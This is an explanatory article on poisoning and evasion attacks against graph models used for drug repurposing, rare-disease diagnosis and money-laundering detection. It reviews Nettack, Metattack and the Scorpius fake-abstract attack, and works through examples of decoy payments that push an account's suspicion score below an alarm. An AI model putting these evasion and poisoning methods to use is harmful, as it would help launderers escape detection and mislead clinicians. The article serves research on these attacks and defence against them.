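# Poisoned data in biomedical and financial graph models: how manipulated links mislead them, and what the errors cost

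## What are these networks, and how does a model use a link?

A graph is a set of nodes and the links between them. In a knowledge graph, the nodes are things such as drugs, genes and diseases, and each link is a claim about two of them, for example that a drug treats a disease. In a transaction network, the nodes are accounts, and each link is a payment between two accounts. Machine-learning models use knowledge graphs to suggest new uses for existing drugs and to help doctors diagnose rare diseases. They use transaction networks to flag fraud and money laundering.

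Outsiders can add links to both biomedical and financial networks. A stranger can post a paper online, and anyone with a bank account can send money, creating a link that a model will later use. Most such links are made in good faith. A manipulated link is one that somebody has added, removed or redirected to mislead the model.

### Two small graphs

Knowledge graphs store each claim as a triple: a subject, a relation and an object. Huang, Chandak and colleagues (2024), in *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing*, describe TxGNN, a model that ranks existing drugs as possible treatments, and one of their cases runs along four triples (with the relations put simply):

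- (amyl nitrite, targets, NPR1)
- (NPR1, associated with, congestive heart failure)
- (congestive heart failure, associated with, AVPR2)
- (AVPR2, associated with, NSIAD)

NPR1 and AVPR2 are genes that help regulate the body's fluids, and NSIAD is a rare disorder of water and sodium balance. None of the four triples lists amyl nitrite as a treatment for NSIAD, but the chain connects the two indirectly, and TxGNN ranked the drug among its top five candidates for the disease. Huang and colleagues warn that predicted drugs still need extensive screening for safety and efficacy. Their full graph has 123,527 nodes and 8,063,026 links of 29 types.

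Triples enter such a graph by two routes. One is software that extracts them from papers. Yang, Xu and colleagues, in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, built a graph this way from 3,818,528 medical papers. A relation-extraction program finds a drug and a disease (or a gene) in the text and determines whether the text relates them. Each relation it extracts becomes one link. Maintainers of such graphs routinely add new papers, and many include preprints, which have not been peer reviewed.

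The other route is the curated database, in which people enter facts by hand. In *OptimusKG*, Vittor, Noori and colleagues assembled 21,813,816 links from 65 datasets, including Reactome, whose curators take molecular reactions from the literature. The two routes overlap, since *OptimusKG* also draws on OnSIDES, a list of side effects that a language model extracted from drug labels. Some graphs are also built from other graphs. TxGNN was trained on PrimeKG, which merges more than 20 sources, according to *CellAwareGNN*, a 2026 paper on a newer model for the same task. Researchers also used PrimeKG to build a graph for diagnosing rare diseases. Vittor and colleagues point out that many biomedical graphs don't record where each link came from, which can make a doubtful claim hard to trace back to its paper.

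A transaction network needs no extraction. The customer pays, and the bank's records gain a row. Here is an invented network of five accounts:

| From | To | Amount | Day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | €900 | Monday |
| A | C | €900 | Monday |
| A | D | €900 | Monday |
| A | B | €60 | Tuesday |
| B | E | €880 | Wednesday |
| C | E | €880 | Wednesday |
| D | E | €880 | Thursday |

Two of the payments run from A to B. Heijmans (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Multigraph Neural Networks*, a Delft master's thesis on money-laundering detection, keeps such parallel links separate because merging them would lose the individual amounts and times. The payments together form a scatter-gather pattern, in which money scatters from A to three intermediaries and gathers again at E. A launderer can use this pattern to hide the connection between the source of a sum and its owner. But the same seven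 rows could also show a café owner paying three employees, including a separate payment for one employee's expenses, and all three paying rent to the same landlord.

That ambiguity affects the two kinds of graph differently. A link in a knowledge graph is a claim that can be false, and somebody can check it, at least in principle. Vittor and colleagues had a literature-search program look for evidence behind a sample of their links. It found support for 70.0% of them, and it found none for 83.4% of a sample of false links. The check is rough in both directions. The program found support for about one false link in six, and the genuine links without support came mostly from experimental databases, where a result can exist before any paper discusses it. Still, a laboratory could settle whether amyl nitrite targets NPR1, and a curator who found the claim false could improve the graph by deleting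 it.

Fact-checking, the obvious remedy for a poisoned knowledge graph, can't expose a deceptive payment, because the payment really happened. Suppose a launderer controls account E and sends small sums from it to a supermarket, a gym and a few private people, so that E resembles a household account. The amounts and dates are correct, and an auditor who compares the model's data with the bank's ledger will find no discrepancy. Only the conclusion that E is a household account is wrong. Heijmans rules out attacks that delete payments, because nobody can erase a settled transaction from the banking record, and allows the simulated attacker only to redirect a payment to a different counterparty.

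### Two ways to turn links into predictions

The simpler method gives every node and every relation its own list of numbers, an embedding, and adjusts those numbers until true triples score high. A standard version is DistMult, from Yang, Yih and colleagues (2014), in *Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases*. Its score for a triple is

score(u, r, v) = Σᵢ uᵢ rᵢ vᵢ

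where u is the embedding of the drug, r that of the relation "treats" and v that of the disease. In words: multiply the first numbers of the three lists together, do the same with the second numbers and so on, and add up the products.

An example with three numbers per list (Yang, Yih and colleagues used a hundred) shows how a ranking comes out. Let "treats" be (2, 1, 0.5) and let the disease be (1, −1, 2). Multiplied position by position, these give (2, −1, 1), and every drug now has to line up with that pattern:

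- Drug P, with embedding (0.9, 0.1, 0.4), scores 1.8 − 0.1 + 0.4 = 2.1.
- Drug Q, with (0.2, 0.8, 0.5), scores 0.4 − 0.8 + 0.5 = 0.1.
- Drug R, with (−0.5, 0.3, 0.6), scores −1.0 − 0.3 + 0.6 = −0.7.

So P ranks first. A real system uses the formula to score every drug in the graph, then sorts the results. Yang, Xu and colleagues' graph has 16,468 drugs, so a researcher who reads only the top ten sees 0.06% of them. A drug's rank matters to that researcher far more than its score, because the rank determines whether anybody considers the drug.

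Where do the numbers come from? Training takes each triple in the graph and makes corrupted copies of it, by swapping in some other drug or some other disease. It treats a copy as false if the graph does not contain it. For each pair of a true triple and a corrupted one, Yang, Yih and colleagues then compute a penalty,

max(0, score of corrupted triple − score of true triple + 1)

which reaches zero once the true triple wins by at least 1. The training program shifts all the embeddings a little in whatever direction reduces the total penalty, and repeats this many times over. Note what counts as "true" in this procedure: presence in the graph, and nothing else. A false claim that has made its way in gets the same upward push as a correct one. And since a drug has a single embedding for all its triples, a push from one claim can also move its score for diseases that the claim never mentioned.

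(DistMult has an oddity. Swapping u and v leaves the score unchanged, so the model treats every relation as if it ran both ways, as Brière, Stosskopf and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the impact of data leakage on the performance of knowledge graph*, embedding models, point out. That is awkward for "inhibits". For "treats" it does little harm, as nobody asks whether a disease treats a drug.)

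The second method is the graph neural network, or GNN. In DistMult alone, a node's embedding is a free quantity that training sets directly. A GNN computes the embedding from the node's surroundings, in rounds of what computer scientists call message passing. In one round, every node collects the current lists of numbers from its neighbours, combines them into one list by some operation that ignores their order (a sum, a mean or a maximum), and merges the result with its own list. As a formula, for a node n in round k:

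hₙ⁽ᵏ⁾ = UPDATE( hₙ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾, AGGREGATE{ hₘ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ : m ∈ N(n) } )

Here hₙ is the node's list of numbers and N(n) is the set of its neighbours. In round zero the list holds only the node's own features, such as an account's age. In the five-account network, one round brings information about B, C and D into E's list. The same round adds information about A to the lists of B, C and D, so a second round brings that information into E's list, although A never paid E.

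The choice of operation affects which patterns a GNN can detect. If B, C and D have identical features, the mean of the three equals the mean of one, so a GNN that averages cannot distinguish an account with three such payers from an account with one, but a GNN that sums can. Heijmans uses a summing design because detecting a pattern like scatter-gather depends on counting counterparties.

TxGNN averages, but separately for each type of relation:

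hₙ⁽ᵏ⁾ = hₙ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ + Σᵣ mean{ Wᵣ hₘ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ : m ∈ Nᵣ(n) }

Nᵣ(n) contains the neighbours that relation r connects to the node, and Wᵣ is a grid of learned weights that transforms their lists before they are averaged. For a disease, the model adds one averaged message from its genes, another from its symptoms, and so on, to the disease's own list. Huang and colleagues then combine the two methods by feeding the finished embeddings of a drug and a disease into the DistMult formula and converting the result into a likelihood between 0 and 1. The last step is simpler for a transaction network, where the model turns the final list for an account such as E into a probability that the account belongs to a suspicious pattern.

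Most links hardly affect the prediction. Huang and colleagues scored every link in their graph for its importance to TxGNN's predictions and kept only the important ones, on average 14.9% of the links. The model performed almost as well as before. It did much worse when it used only the other 85.1%.

### What the systems do, and how to count their errors

TxGNN is a model for drug repurposing, the search for new uses of existing drugs. It covers 7,957 candidate drugs and 17,080 diseases, 92% of which have no approved drug in the graph. For diseases with no known treatment, it uses information from diseases with similar genes and symptoms. Huang and colleagues compared its suggestions with the records of 1,272,085 adults in the Mount Sinai health system in New York, and found that doctors there already prescribed its top-ranked new drugs unusually often to patients with the relevant disease.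 This pattern is consistent with the model being useful, but it does not show that the drugs work, and Huang and colleagues mention confounders.

*Few Shot Learning for Phenotype-Driven Diagnosis of Patients with Rare Genetic Diseases* (Alsentzer, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents SHEPHERD, a model for diagnosing rare diseases. "Few shot" means that the model has very few diagnosed examples of each disease to learn from, because few exist; the knowledge graph partly makes up for this shortage. SHEPHERD starts from a patient's signs and symptoms, suggests diagnoses and retrieves other patients with similar conditions. In finance, Heijmans cites a financial-crime system by Blanuša and colleagues that searches payments for cycles and scatter-gather patterns in real time and passes them to the detector as features. That system is in live use, whereas the published evidence for TxGNN and SHEPHERD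 comes from tests on existing data.

All of these models make two kinds of error. A false positive is a wrong alert or recommendation, and a false negative is a real case that the model misses. Suppose that 50 of a bank's 10,000 accounts launder money, and that a model raises 100 alerts, of which 40 are right. The model has produced 60 false positives and 10 false negatives. Its precision, the share of alerts that are right, is 40%, and its recall, the share of real cases that it catches, is 80%. Accuracy, the share of all accounts classified correctly, is a poor guide here because this model scores 99.3%, while a model that never raised an alert would score 99.5%.

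Precision and recall also depend on the threshold, which is how suspicious an account must look before the system raises an alert. A lower threshold catches more launderers but usually flags more innocent customers too. PR-AUC (Huang and colleagues write AUPRC) is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall across all thresholds. A perfect model scores 1. Random alerts would score about 0.005 at this bank, the share of its accounts that launder money, so a model can't score well just because laundering is rare. For ranked lists of drugs, researchers often count how many of the correct answers appear in the top ten.

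A high score of either kind can still overstate how well a model works. TxGNN reached a PR-AUC of 0.913 when Huang and colleagues hid randomly chosen treatments and had the model recover them, but they regard that test as too easy, because a model can pass it by picking drugs that resemble a disease's known treatments. Brière and colleagues trained several other models, though not TxGNN, on the graph behind SHEPHERD. They tested the models first on hidden links from that graph, then on treatments for rare diseases from Orphanet, an independent database. The best embedding-only model, a relative of DistMult, ranked the correct answer in its top ten 46% of the time on the first test and 3.1% of the time on the second. GNNs did no better. On another graph, BioKG, the best GNN fell from 0.54 to 0.002 on a scale where 1 means that the right answer always comes first. Part of the reason is probably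 degree, the number of links that a node has. The drugs in the Orphanet test had a median of 529 links, compared with 1,196 for the drugs in the test on hidden links.

Measuring the damage from an attack requires comparing the model's results on the same test before and after the manipulation, because a model can miss 97 of every 100 correct answers even without an attack.

### Poisoning, evasion and what the attacker knows

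Researchers divide attacks by their timing. Poisoning changes the data that go into a model or its graph, so that later predictions go wrong. *Safety in Graph Machine Learning*, a survey by Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), describes it as inserting malicious data into the training set. Evasion changes the input to a finished model at prediction time and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. For example, a spammer can poison a spam filter by slipping mislabelled messages into its training data, or evade it by writing "v1agra" instead of "viagra".

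Evasion and poisoning can overlap on a graph, because the training data and the input can be the same object. Suppose the bank's GNN scores account E the morning after the launderer makes decoy payments from it. The payments change E's neighbourhood and therefore its embedding, but not the model's parameters, so this is evasion. A month later, the bank retrains the model on its recent records. The same payments are now part of the training data, so they have become poison without further action by the launderer. If no investigator has caught E by then, they may also be labelled "innocent".

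How soon a new link can affect a model's output depends on the type of model. An embedding-only model such as DistMult stores a fixed list of numbers for each node, so a new link has no effect until the model is retrained, and any attack must be poisoning. A GNN recomputes its embeddings from whatever links are present, so a new link can affect its output immediately. Heijmans trains on one set of transaction networks and tests on separate ones, to imitate a bank that must judge new accounts without retraining. An attack on those test networks is evasion. Most of the biomedical attacks are poisoning, because published knowledge graphs are updated periodically and the models that use them are retrained periodically.

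Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model's design and parameters, and so can calculate which change to the graph would do the most harm. A black-box attacker sees at most the model's outputs. Heijmans assumes a white-box attacker who also has the training data, and calls this the conservative choice because a model that withstands the strongest attacker should withstand weaker ones. But a successful white-box attack in a simulation does not show that a real criminal, who knows far less, could find the same weak spot.

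Real attackers come closer to the white-box ideal in medicine than in finance. Huang and colleagues have put their whole graph online for download and TxGNN's predictions on a public website, and Vittor and colleagues have released the data and code of OptimusKG. Somebody who wants to promote a drug could train a close copy of a model on the public graph, test false claims on the copy, and publish only the one that works best. A bank publishes neither its customers' payments nor its detector, so the launderer who pays from account E has to guess at both and may get no feedback except that the account is still open.

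## Why can one manipulated link change a prediction?

A manipulated link changes a GNN's input directly, but affects an embedding-only model such as DistMult only through training. Two small examples with invented numbers show how much each kind of model's prediction can change.

### An account with four neighbours

Suppose that a bank's model gives every account a suspicion score. Half of the score is the account's own value, and the other half is the mean of its neighbours' values. One account has a value of 0.7, and its four neighbours have values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.2, which average 0.7. Its score is

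0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.70

The alarm sounds above 0.5, so the bank investigates.

Now suppose that the owner had first sent small payments to six ordinary accounts, each with a value of 0. The neighbours' values still add up to 2.8, but the model divides by ten instead of four, so the mean is 0.28 and the score is

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.28 = 0.49

The score does not trigger an alarm. With five decoys it would have been 0.506, just too high to avoid one. All the suspicious payments are still in the data, but the decoys dilute their effect on the score.

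A single decoy is enough to change the prediction if the account starts close to the threshold. With four neighbours that average 0.35, the score would be 0.525, and adding one neighbour with a value of 0 would lower it to 0.49.

A decoy's effect also depends on how many neighbours the account has. An account with 40 neighbours that average 0.7 also starts at 0.70, but the first decoy lowers its score by less than 0.01, compared with 0.07 for the account with four. Its owner needs 54 decoys to bring the score below the alarm threshold. Both accounts need about four decoys for every three genuine neighbours, rounded up. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) reports this proportionality in experiments. When the attacker could change as many links as the target already had, the attack succeeded against the same fraction of one-link nodes as five-link nodes.

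Real GNNs are more complicated. If a GNN adds up the messages from a node's neighbours instead of averaging them, a neighbour whose message is zero doesn't change the score, so the attacker has to find neighbours whose messages lower it. Some defences replace the mean with an operation that is less sensitive to a few unusual neighbours.

### A drug with one false claim

For the embedding example, take a drug with the embedding u = (0.2, 0.1), the relation "treats" with r = (1, 1) and a disease with v = (0.9, 0.8). The DistMult score of the triple is

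0.2 × 1 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.26

The drug does not treat the disease, but somebody has published a claim that it does, and the triple is now in the graph. Training therefore raises its score. The score rises fastest when u moves in the direction of r and v multiplied position by position, which is (0.9, 0.8). A step of size 0.5 adds half of that to u:

(0.2, 0.1) + 0.5 × (0.9, 0.8) = (0.65, 0.5)

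The new score is 0.65 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.985, nearly four times the old one. To keep the arithmetic short, this step keeps r and v fixed and ignores the corrupted copies. The drug's score for a similar disease, with the embedding (0.8, 0.9), also rises from 0.25 to 0.97.

Genuine triples can limit the movement. Suppose the drug also has a genuine triple whose relation and object multiply to (−0.4, −0.2). That triple scores higher when u moves the other way, so it partly cancels the false claim's push. If both act in the same step, u ends up at (0.45, 0.4) and the false triple scores 0.725. With three such triples, the false triple scores 0.205, less than before the attack.

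Not every genuine triple pulls against the manipulated link, and one that already beats its corrupted copies by the required margin doesn't pull at all. But a drug with hundreds of links will usually have some that pull back, while a drug with two may have none. *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding* (Zhang, Zheng et al., 2019) reaches the same conclusion from the formula that training minimises: the more neighbours an entity has, the less a change at one of them shifts its embedding.

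### How an attacker chooses the links

In both examples the attacker's best move was obvious. In a real graph it isn't, and researchers write the attacker's problem as an optimisation on two levels:

maximise A( f(G′; θ*) ) over all graphs G′ that differ from G in at most k links,

where θ* is the θ that minimises L( f(G′; θ) )

G is the genuine graph and G′ the manipulated one. The model f has parameters θ, L is the penalty that training minimises, and A measures the attacker's success, such as the score of a promoted drug or the share of accounts that the model gets wrong. The attacker chooses at most k link changes to maximise A, given that the model will then train on the changed graph. An evasion attack involves no retraining, so the lower level, which represents training, is omitted.

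The two levels mean that solving the problem takes a lot of computation, because each candidate graph needs its own training run and there are far too many candidates to try. Much of this research relies on Cora-ML, a network of 2,810 scientific papers with 7,981 citation links. It has about 3.9 million pairs of papers, and each pair could gain or lose a link, so there are nearly eight trillion combinations of just two changes. Links are also either present or absent, so an attacker can't adjust them in small steps the way training adjusts an embedding.

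Four attacks from 2018 to 2021 established the main ways around this problem. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) introduced Nettack, a program that avoids the repeated training. Nettack trains a simplified stand-in for the real model once, on the genuine graph. With the stand-in's parameters fixed, it calculates exactly how far each permitted change would push a chosen node towards a wrong class. It makes the best change, recalculates, and repeats this until it reaches the limit on changes. It rejects any change that would visibly alter the graph's overall degree distribution, since a defender might notice.

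Zügner and colleagues then trained real GNNs on the changed graph. On Cora-ML, where the task is to predict a paper's topic, a standard GNN called a graph convolutional network (GCN) classified 90% of the target papers correctly before the attack and 1% after it. For each target, Nettack could make up to two more changes than the target had links, altering either links or words in the abstracts. Linking targets to random papers on other topics was much less effective, leaving 61% of them correctly classified.

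Metattack, which Zügner and Günnemann (2019) present in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, deals with the lower level directly. It lets links take fractional strengths during the calculation. It trains a stand-in model for 100 steps, then works backwards through all of them to estimate how a slight change in each link's strength would have affected the final errors. This estimate is the meta-gradient. Metattack then adds or removes the one link with the largest estimated effect and trains the model again from the start.

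Metattack tries to worsen predictions across the whole graph, whereas Nettack targets one node. Changing 5% of the links in Cora-ML, about 400 of them, raised a GCN's error rate from 16.6% to 24.5%. The attacker knew the whole graph but not the model under attack. *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective* (2024) later found that attacks using meta-gradients, which work back through training, spread their changes unevenly over a graph, while a gradient method that doesn't work back through training showed no such pattern. This suggests the meta-gradient is itself biased and may lead attacks to miss more damaging links.

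Both programs assume that all links are of one kind. For knowledge graphs, which have many kinds, Zhang and colleagues estimate the influence of each fact. To make a true fact look false, they find the direction in which the embedding of its subject would have to move. Then they calculate how much better each false fact they could add would fit after that move than before, and add the facts with the largest gains. With a DistMult score, this means measuring how well a fact's push, (0.9, 0.8) in the example above, lines up with the desired direction. To attack by deleting facts, they remove the ones that hold the embedding in place.

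In one experiment, researchers attacked 100 facts from WN18, a graph of relations between English words. The model was TransE, which adds the relation's embedding to the subject's and measures how close the result is to the object's. Deleting one well-chosen fact per target cut the share of correct answers ranked in the top ten from 70% to 26%, while deleting a random fact left it almost unchanged at 71%. An attacker who can only publish papers can't delete facts, but can add them. Adding six facts per target lowered the share less, to 53%.

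*Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns* (Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues, 2021) narrows the search by using logical regularities that embedding models learn. Its targets are also true facts, and the attack demotes each one by promoting a false rival, the decoy. The attacker adds triples from which the model will infer the decoy, rather than adding the decoy itself. In the paper's fraud example, a model correctly predicts that Karl is an associate of Joe, a mobster. The attacker adds links that connect Karl to Bob, who is above suspicion, and the model stops predicting the link to Joe.

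The experiments used three patterns: symmetry (if x relates to y, then y relates to x), inversion ("owns" and "is owned by") and composition (two links in a row imply a third). Symmetry worked best. DistMult ignores a link's direction, so adding the reversed decoy also raises the decoy's score. On WN18RR, a revised version of WN18, this lowered DistMult's average reciprocal rank (1 is perfect) from 0.90 to 0.57 for the targeted facts, all of which the model had originally ranked in its top ten.

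However, Bhardwaj and colleagues assume a white-box attacker, and their composition attack backfired against TransE, raising its score on the target facts from 0.36 to at least 0.53. In a drug graph, a check on the types of subject and object would reject the symmetry attack on a relation such as "treats", because the reversed triple would have a disease treating a drug. The attack would pass unnoticed for a relation such as "interacts with". Scorpius, the attack by Yang, Xu and colleagues on a medical graph, is limited to claims that a paper could plausibly make.

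### A link that never touches the target

An attacker with no access to the target can still affect it, because a change two steps away reaches the target after two rounds of message passing.

The target account in the earlier example has four neighbours and a score of 0.70. If the attacker controls one neighbour and uses decoys to lower its value from 0.9 to 0.4, the neighbours' mean falls from 0.7 to 0.575 and the target's score falls to about 0.64. The target's score drops by only about 0.06 because the model averages the four neighbours' values and then halves the result. To stop the alarm this way, the attacker would have to lower the values of several neighbours at once.

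Zügner and colleagues tested this type of attack, which they call an influencer attack, by allowing changes only at five randomly chosen neighbours of each target. On Cora-ML, 67% of targets were still assigned the correct topic, compared with 1% under direct attack. On a network of political blogs, the influencer attack reduced correct predictions only from 93% to 86%. A direct attack did substantial damage when the attacker could see only a tenth of Cora-ML, whereas an influencer attack required the attacker to see about three quarters.

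The evidence for embeddings is weaker. Zhang and colleagues changed facts about entities one step from the target and relied on training to spread the effect to the target. Even with 20 added facts per target, the share of correct answers ranked in the top ten on WN18 fell only from 70% to 67%. With 100 targets, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. They argue that such attacks are still worth using because they are hard to find. Someone who doubts a prediction can check every fact about the drug and the disease, but the number of facts to check grows exponentially with distance from them.

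Poisoning can also reach the target through the model's parameters, which all nodes share. Zügner and Günnemann separated this effect from the direct effect of the links by changing a quarter of the links in Cora-ML. A GCN trained on the genuine graph classified 85% of papers correctly on that graph and 83% on the poisoned one. A GCN trained on the poisoned graph classified only 52% correctly, even on the genuine graph, so nearly all the harm came through training. A node can therefore become misclassified with no manipulated link near it, and a defender who removes the false links also has to retrain the model.

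### Hubs

Most graphs contain a few hubs, nodes with far more links than the rest. *Elucidating the semantics-topology trade-off for knowledge inference-based pharmacological discovery* (Sosa, Neculae and colleagues, 2024) reports link counts for two biomedical knowledge graphs. In GNBR, which software extracted from the abstracts of medical papers, the median node has 3 links and the largest hub has about 8,200. In the part of Hetionet used in the paper, which comes from structured databases, the median node has 17 links and the largest hub has about 8,800. At least half of the nodes in GNBR have three links or fewer, so a single false link added to one of them would make up a quarter or more of its total.

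Hubs are hard to attack for the same reason as the account with 40 neighbours. *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) measured the smallest number of link changes needed to change each node's predicted class in two citation networks, and found that this number was higher for nodes with more neighbours. *Cluster Attack* (2021), which attaches fake nodes to the nodes it targets, also succeeded less often against nodes with many neighbours.

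A false link to a hub tends to mislead a GCN less than one to a node with few neighbours, because a GCN divides each message by the square root of the product of the two nodes' degrees (counting each node as one of its own neighbours). For a target of degree 4, a message from a neighbour of degree 4 has a weight of 1/√16, or 0.25, while a message from a neighbour of degree 100 has a weight of 1/√400, or 0.05. *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that low-degree nodes are both easier to attack and more harmful as attackers. A launderer facing such a model would therefore gain less from paying a supermarket with thousands of customers than from paying a few private accounts that deal with few others. Newly created nodes also start with few links, and *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (2020),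 a review, describes an attack that injects fake nodes and links them up one at a time while keeping the graph's overall statistics close to the original.

In knowledge graphs, hubs also distort predictions without any attacker. Sosa and colleagues tested how much embedding models use the meaning of a link by randomly reassigning the relations in GNBR, except in the "treats" triples they wanted to predict. This should have ruined the predictions if the models relied on the meaning of the links. It lowered the performance of TransE by 16% and that of RotatE, a more expressive model, by only 2%. They then thinned the graph to a quarter of its triples, removing mainly those that involved hubs. On the thinned graph, the same reassignment lowered performance by 30% for TransE and 22% for RotatE. Much of the models' apparent skill on the full graph had therefore come from which nodes have many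 links.

A model that pays little attention to the relationship a link represents is probably easier to poison. A poisoner would not need to claim that a drug treats a disease. A more mundane false claim that connects the drug to the right part of the graph might also raise the drug's rank, and would attract less scrutiny. Sosa and colleagues did not test any attacks, so this is an inference from their results.

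### What later tests changed

The early success rates look alarming partly because of how researchers set up the tests. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) repeated seven attacks under the same rules, in more than 453,000 experiments. Earlier studies mostly chose targets as Nettack did: ten nodes the model classified with high confidence, ten it barely got right, and twenty at random. A random draw seldom includes hubs, so Ngo and colleagues added the ten nodes with the most links and the ten with the fewest. They also tuned each model before attacking it, as someone planning to use it would.

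With one change per target, Nettack's poisoning changed an ordinary GCN's prediction for 33.5% of the chosen nodes in Cora. The figure was 7.5% for GNNGuard, a GNN with a built-in defence. So one link can change a prediction, but for most nodes it doesn't. For high-degree nodes, error rates after an attack ranged from 5% to 28% even without a defence.

That last finding seems to contradict the 2018 results, in which only 5% of nodes with more than a hundred links were still classified correctly after a Nettack attack. Most of the difference comes from the budget, the number of changes each attack could make. Nettack's budget grew with the target's degree, so a node with 100 links faced 102 changes, while Ngo and colleagues allowed between one and five. *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning* (2018) also used a growing budget, the node's degree plus three, and caused errors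 for 77.89% of the nodes in Cora. Which budget is realistic depends on how hard links are to add. A hundred small payments cost little, though they may draw attention, while producing a hundred papers about one drug would take a lot of work.

Large graphs are also harder to attack. On a citation network of 169,343 papers, only three of the seven attacks finished within 120 hours. TxGNN's graph has somewhat fewer nodes but about seven times as many links. Still, size does not protect a graph's nodes from an efficient enough attack. SGA, which examines only a small region around the target, flipped 36.7% of targets in the citation network with one change and 58.7% with five.

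Which attack works best also depends on the graph. Nettack was the strongest overall in citation networks, where linked papers usually share a topic. Ngo and colleagues also used two networks in which neighbours mostly belong to different classes. On one, Squirrel, Nettack's poisoning flipped 2.8% of targets with one change, while PR-BCD's flipped 70.3%. A payment network may well resemble Squirrel more than a citation network like Cora, since launderers deal with many honest accounts. Success against a citation network is therefore a poor guide to which attack would work against a bank. Heijmans's attack on transaction networks is closer to the real problem.

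## How have researchers poisoned biomedical knowledge graphs?

Most of the attacks described so far write links directly into the graph. Someone who wants to promote a drug rarely has that access, but they can publish a paper and hope that extraction software turns one of its sentences into a triple. Yang, Xu and colleagues simulated this route, from paper to drug ranking, with their attack program Scorpius (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2024).

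Yang and colleagues' graph has 59,927 nodes, including 5,379 diseases and 38,080 genes. Software extracted it from 3.8 million abstracts in Medline, a large index of medical papers. An attack on such a graph can fail if the extraction software misses the false claim in the paper, or if the ranking model hardly responds to the new link. Yang and colleagues tested extraction and ranking separately before they ran the full attack.

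### One false link

To test the ranking step, the researchers inserted a single link between a drug and a disease directly into the graph, without using a paper. They paired each of the 80 drugs that appear most often in Medline with five randomly chosen diseases, then compared the drug's rank for that disease before and after the insertion. They used DistMult and two other embedding models, ComplEx and ConvE. Before the insertion, 1.9% of the drugs ranked in the top ten for their disease. Afterwards, 64.3% ranked in the top ten and 48.2% ranked first.

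Some rise is unsurprising, since training raises the score of every triple in the graph. But drugs that appear often in Medline should have many genuine links that limit how far their embeddings move. A likely explanation is that the disease's embedding moved towards the drug's, which would also raise the drug's score. The average node in this graph has only about ten links, so a randomly chosen disease may have few to limit that movement.

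ConvE changed less than the other two models. It runs the embeddings through a small neural network that uses the same parameters for the whole graph, and Yang and colleagues think this makes it less sensitive to any one link.

### One fake abstract

The extraction step relies on grammar. One program marks the names of drugs, genes and diseases in a sentence, another parses the sentence, and the words that connect two names determine the relation between them. If several papers give different relations for the same pair, the most frequent one is kept. If no earlier paper has connected the pair, a single abstract determines the relation.

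Yang and colleagues picked 2,000 such drug-disease pairs and made a crude fake abstract for each by swapping the two names into a real one. In one example, a trial of eye drops in 28 patients becomes a trial of "nucleotide" for aspermia, a lack of semen. They ran four extraction programs on the fakes, and at least 30% of the pairs were connected (40% according to the paper's introduction). They then also replaced 60% of the words to see whether a fake could pass a plagiarism check. The resulting text is close to gibberish, but the programs still connected at least 20% of the pairs.

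The crude method fails more often than it works. Any human reader would immediately spot the worst of these abstracts, but nobody reads 3.8 million abstracts, and the extraction programs don't check whether a sentence makes sense.

Scorpius, the more careful version, first selects which false claim to make. A direct claim that the drug treats the disease has a large effect but may also look suspicious, so the program also considers other links among the nodes near the drug and the disease. It scores each candidate for its estimated effect on the drug's rank and for its plausibility according to a model trained on the genuine graph, then multiplies the two scores. With invented numbers, a direct claim that scores 0.6 for effect and 0.1 for plausibility gets 0.06, while a claim about a related gene that scores 0.3 and 0.4 gets 0.12, so the program picks the claim about the gene.

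ChatGPT then drafts an abstract that contains the claim, and BioBART, a language model for biomedical text, rewrites it. The rewriting makes the text harder to recognise as ChatGPT's work and makes extraction software more likely to find the claim. Yang and colleagues added each abstract to the millions of real ones and reran the extraction and ranking from the start.

Adding one abstract moved the drug into the top ten for 71.3% of drug-disease pairs in which it already ranked in the top 1,000, roughly the best 6% of all drugs in the graph. The figure for directly inserting a link is lower, at 64.3%, but the two percentages have different starting points, and a drug that starts in 12,000th place has much further to climb. Yang and colleagues treat direct insertion as the upper limit for any attack made through a paper. When they compared the two methods on the same pairs, Scorpius came close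 to that limit without passing it.

They also tried to promote a drug for all diseases at once, this time ranking drugs by PageRank, which treats a node as important if other important nodes link to it. Each node divides its importance equally among the nodes it links to, so the most useful false link comes from an important node with few outgoing links. For example, a false link from a node with an importance of 0.004 and three existing outgoing links would pass 0.001 to the drug, while one from a node with an importance of 0.01 and 99 existing outgoing links would pass only 0.0001.

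Four of the ten drugs that gained most from this method reached the top ten with only four inserted links. Fake abstracts were noticeably less effective than inserted links, and Yang and colleagues conclude that influencing all diseases with one abstract is much harder than influencing a single disease. This part of the study also has less bearing on patients, because a researcher looking for a treatment wants the drugs most relevant to one disease and wouldn't necessarily notice a drug that is important in the graph overall.

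### What made the attack easier or harder

Rare drugs were easier to promote than common ones, as would be expected from their smaller number of links. To imitate a drug that has just come onto the market, Yang and colleagues deleted every link of an existing drug and then attacked. These "new" drugs were also more vulnerable. A company has the most to gain from promoting a drug when it is new, but the main experiment used the 80 most common drugs. Its result may therefore understate the risk for the drugs that somebody would want to promote.

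The attack was less effective on larger graphs. Yang and colleagues shrank their graph to 20,000 nodes in one series of tests. In another, they used links from PrimeKG, the graph on which TxGNN was trained, to enlarge it to 120,000 nodes of ten types. At each size they chose targets with the same starting rank, so that a longer list of drugs wouldn't distort the comparison. The attack still worked on the largest graph, though the evidence comes from tests with a lenient filter. They did not attack TxGNN itself, and a GNN may respond differently from an embedding-only model.

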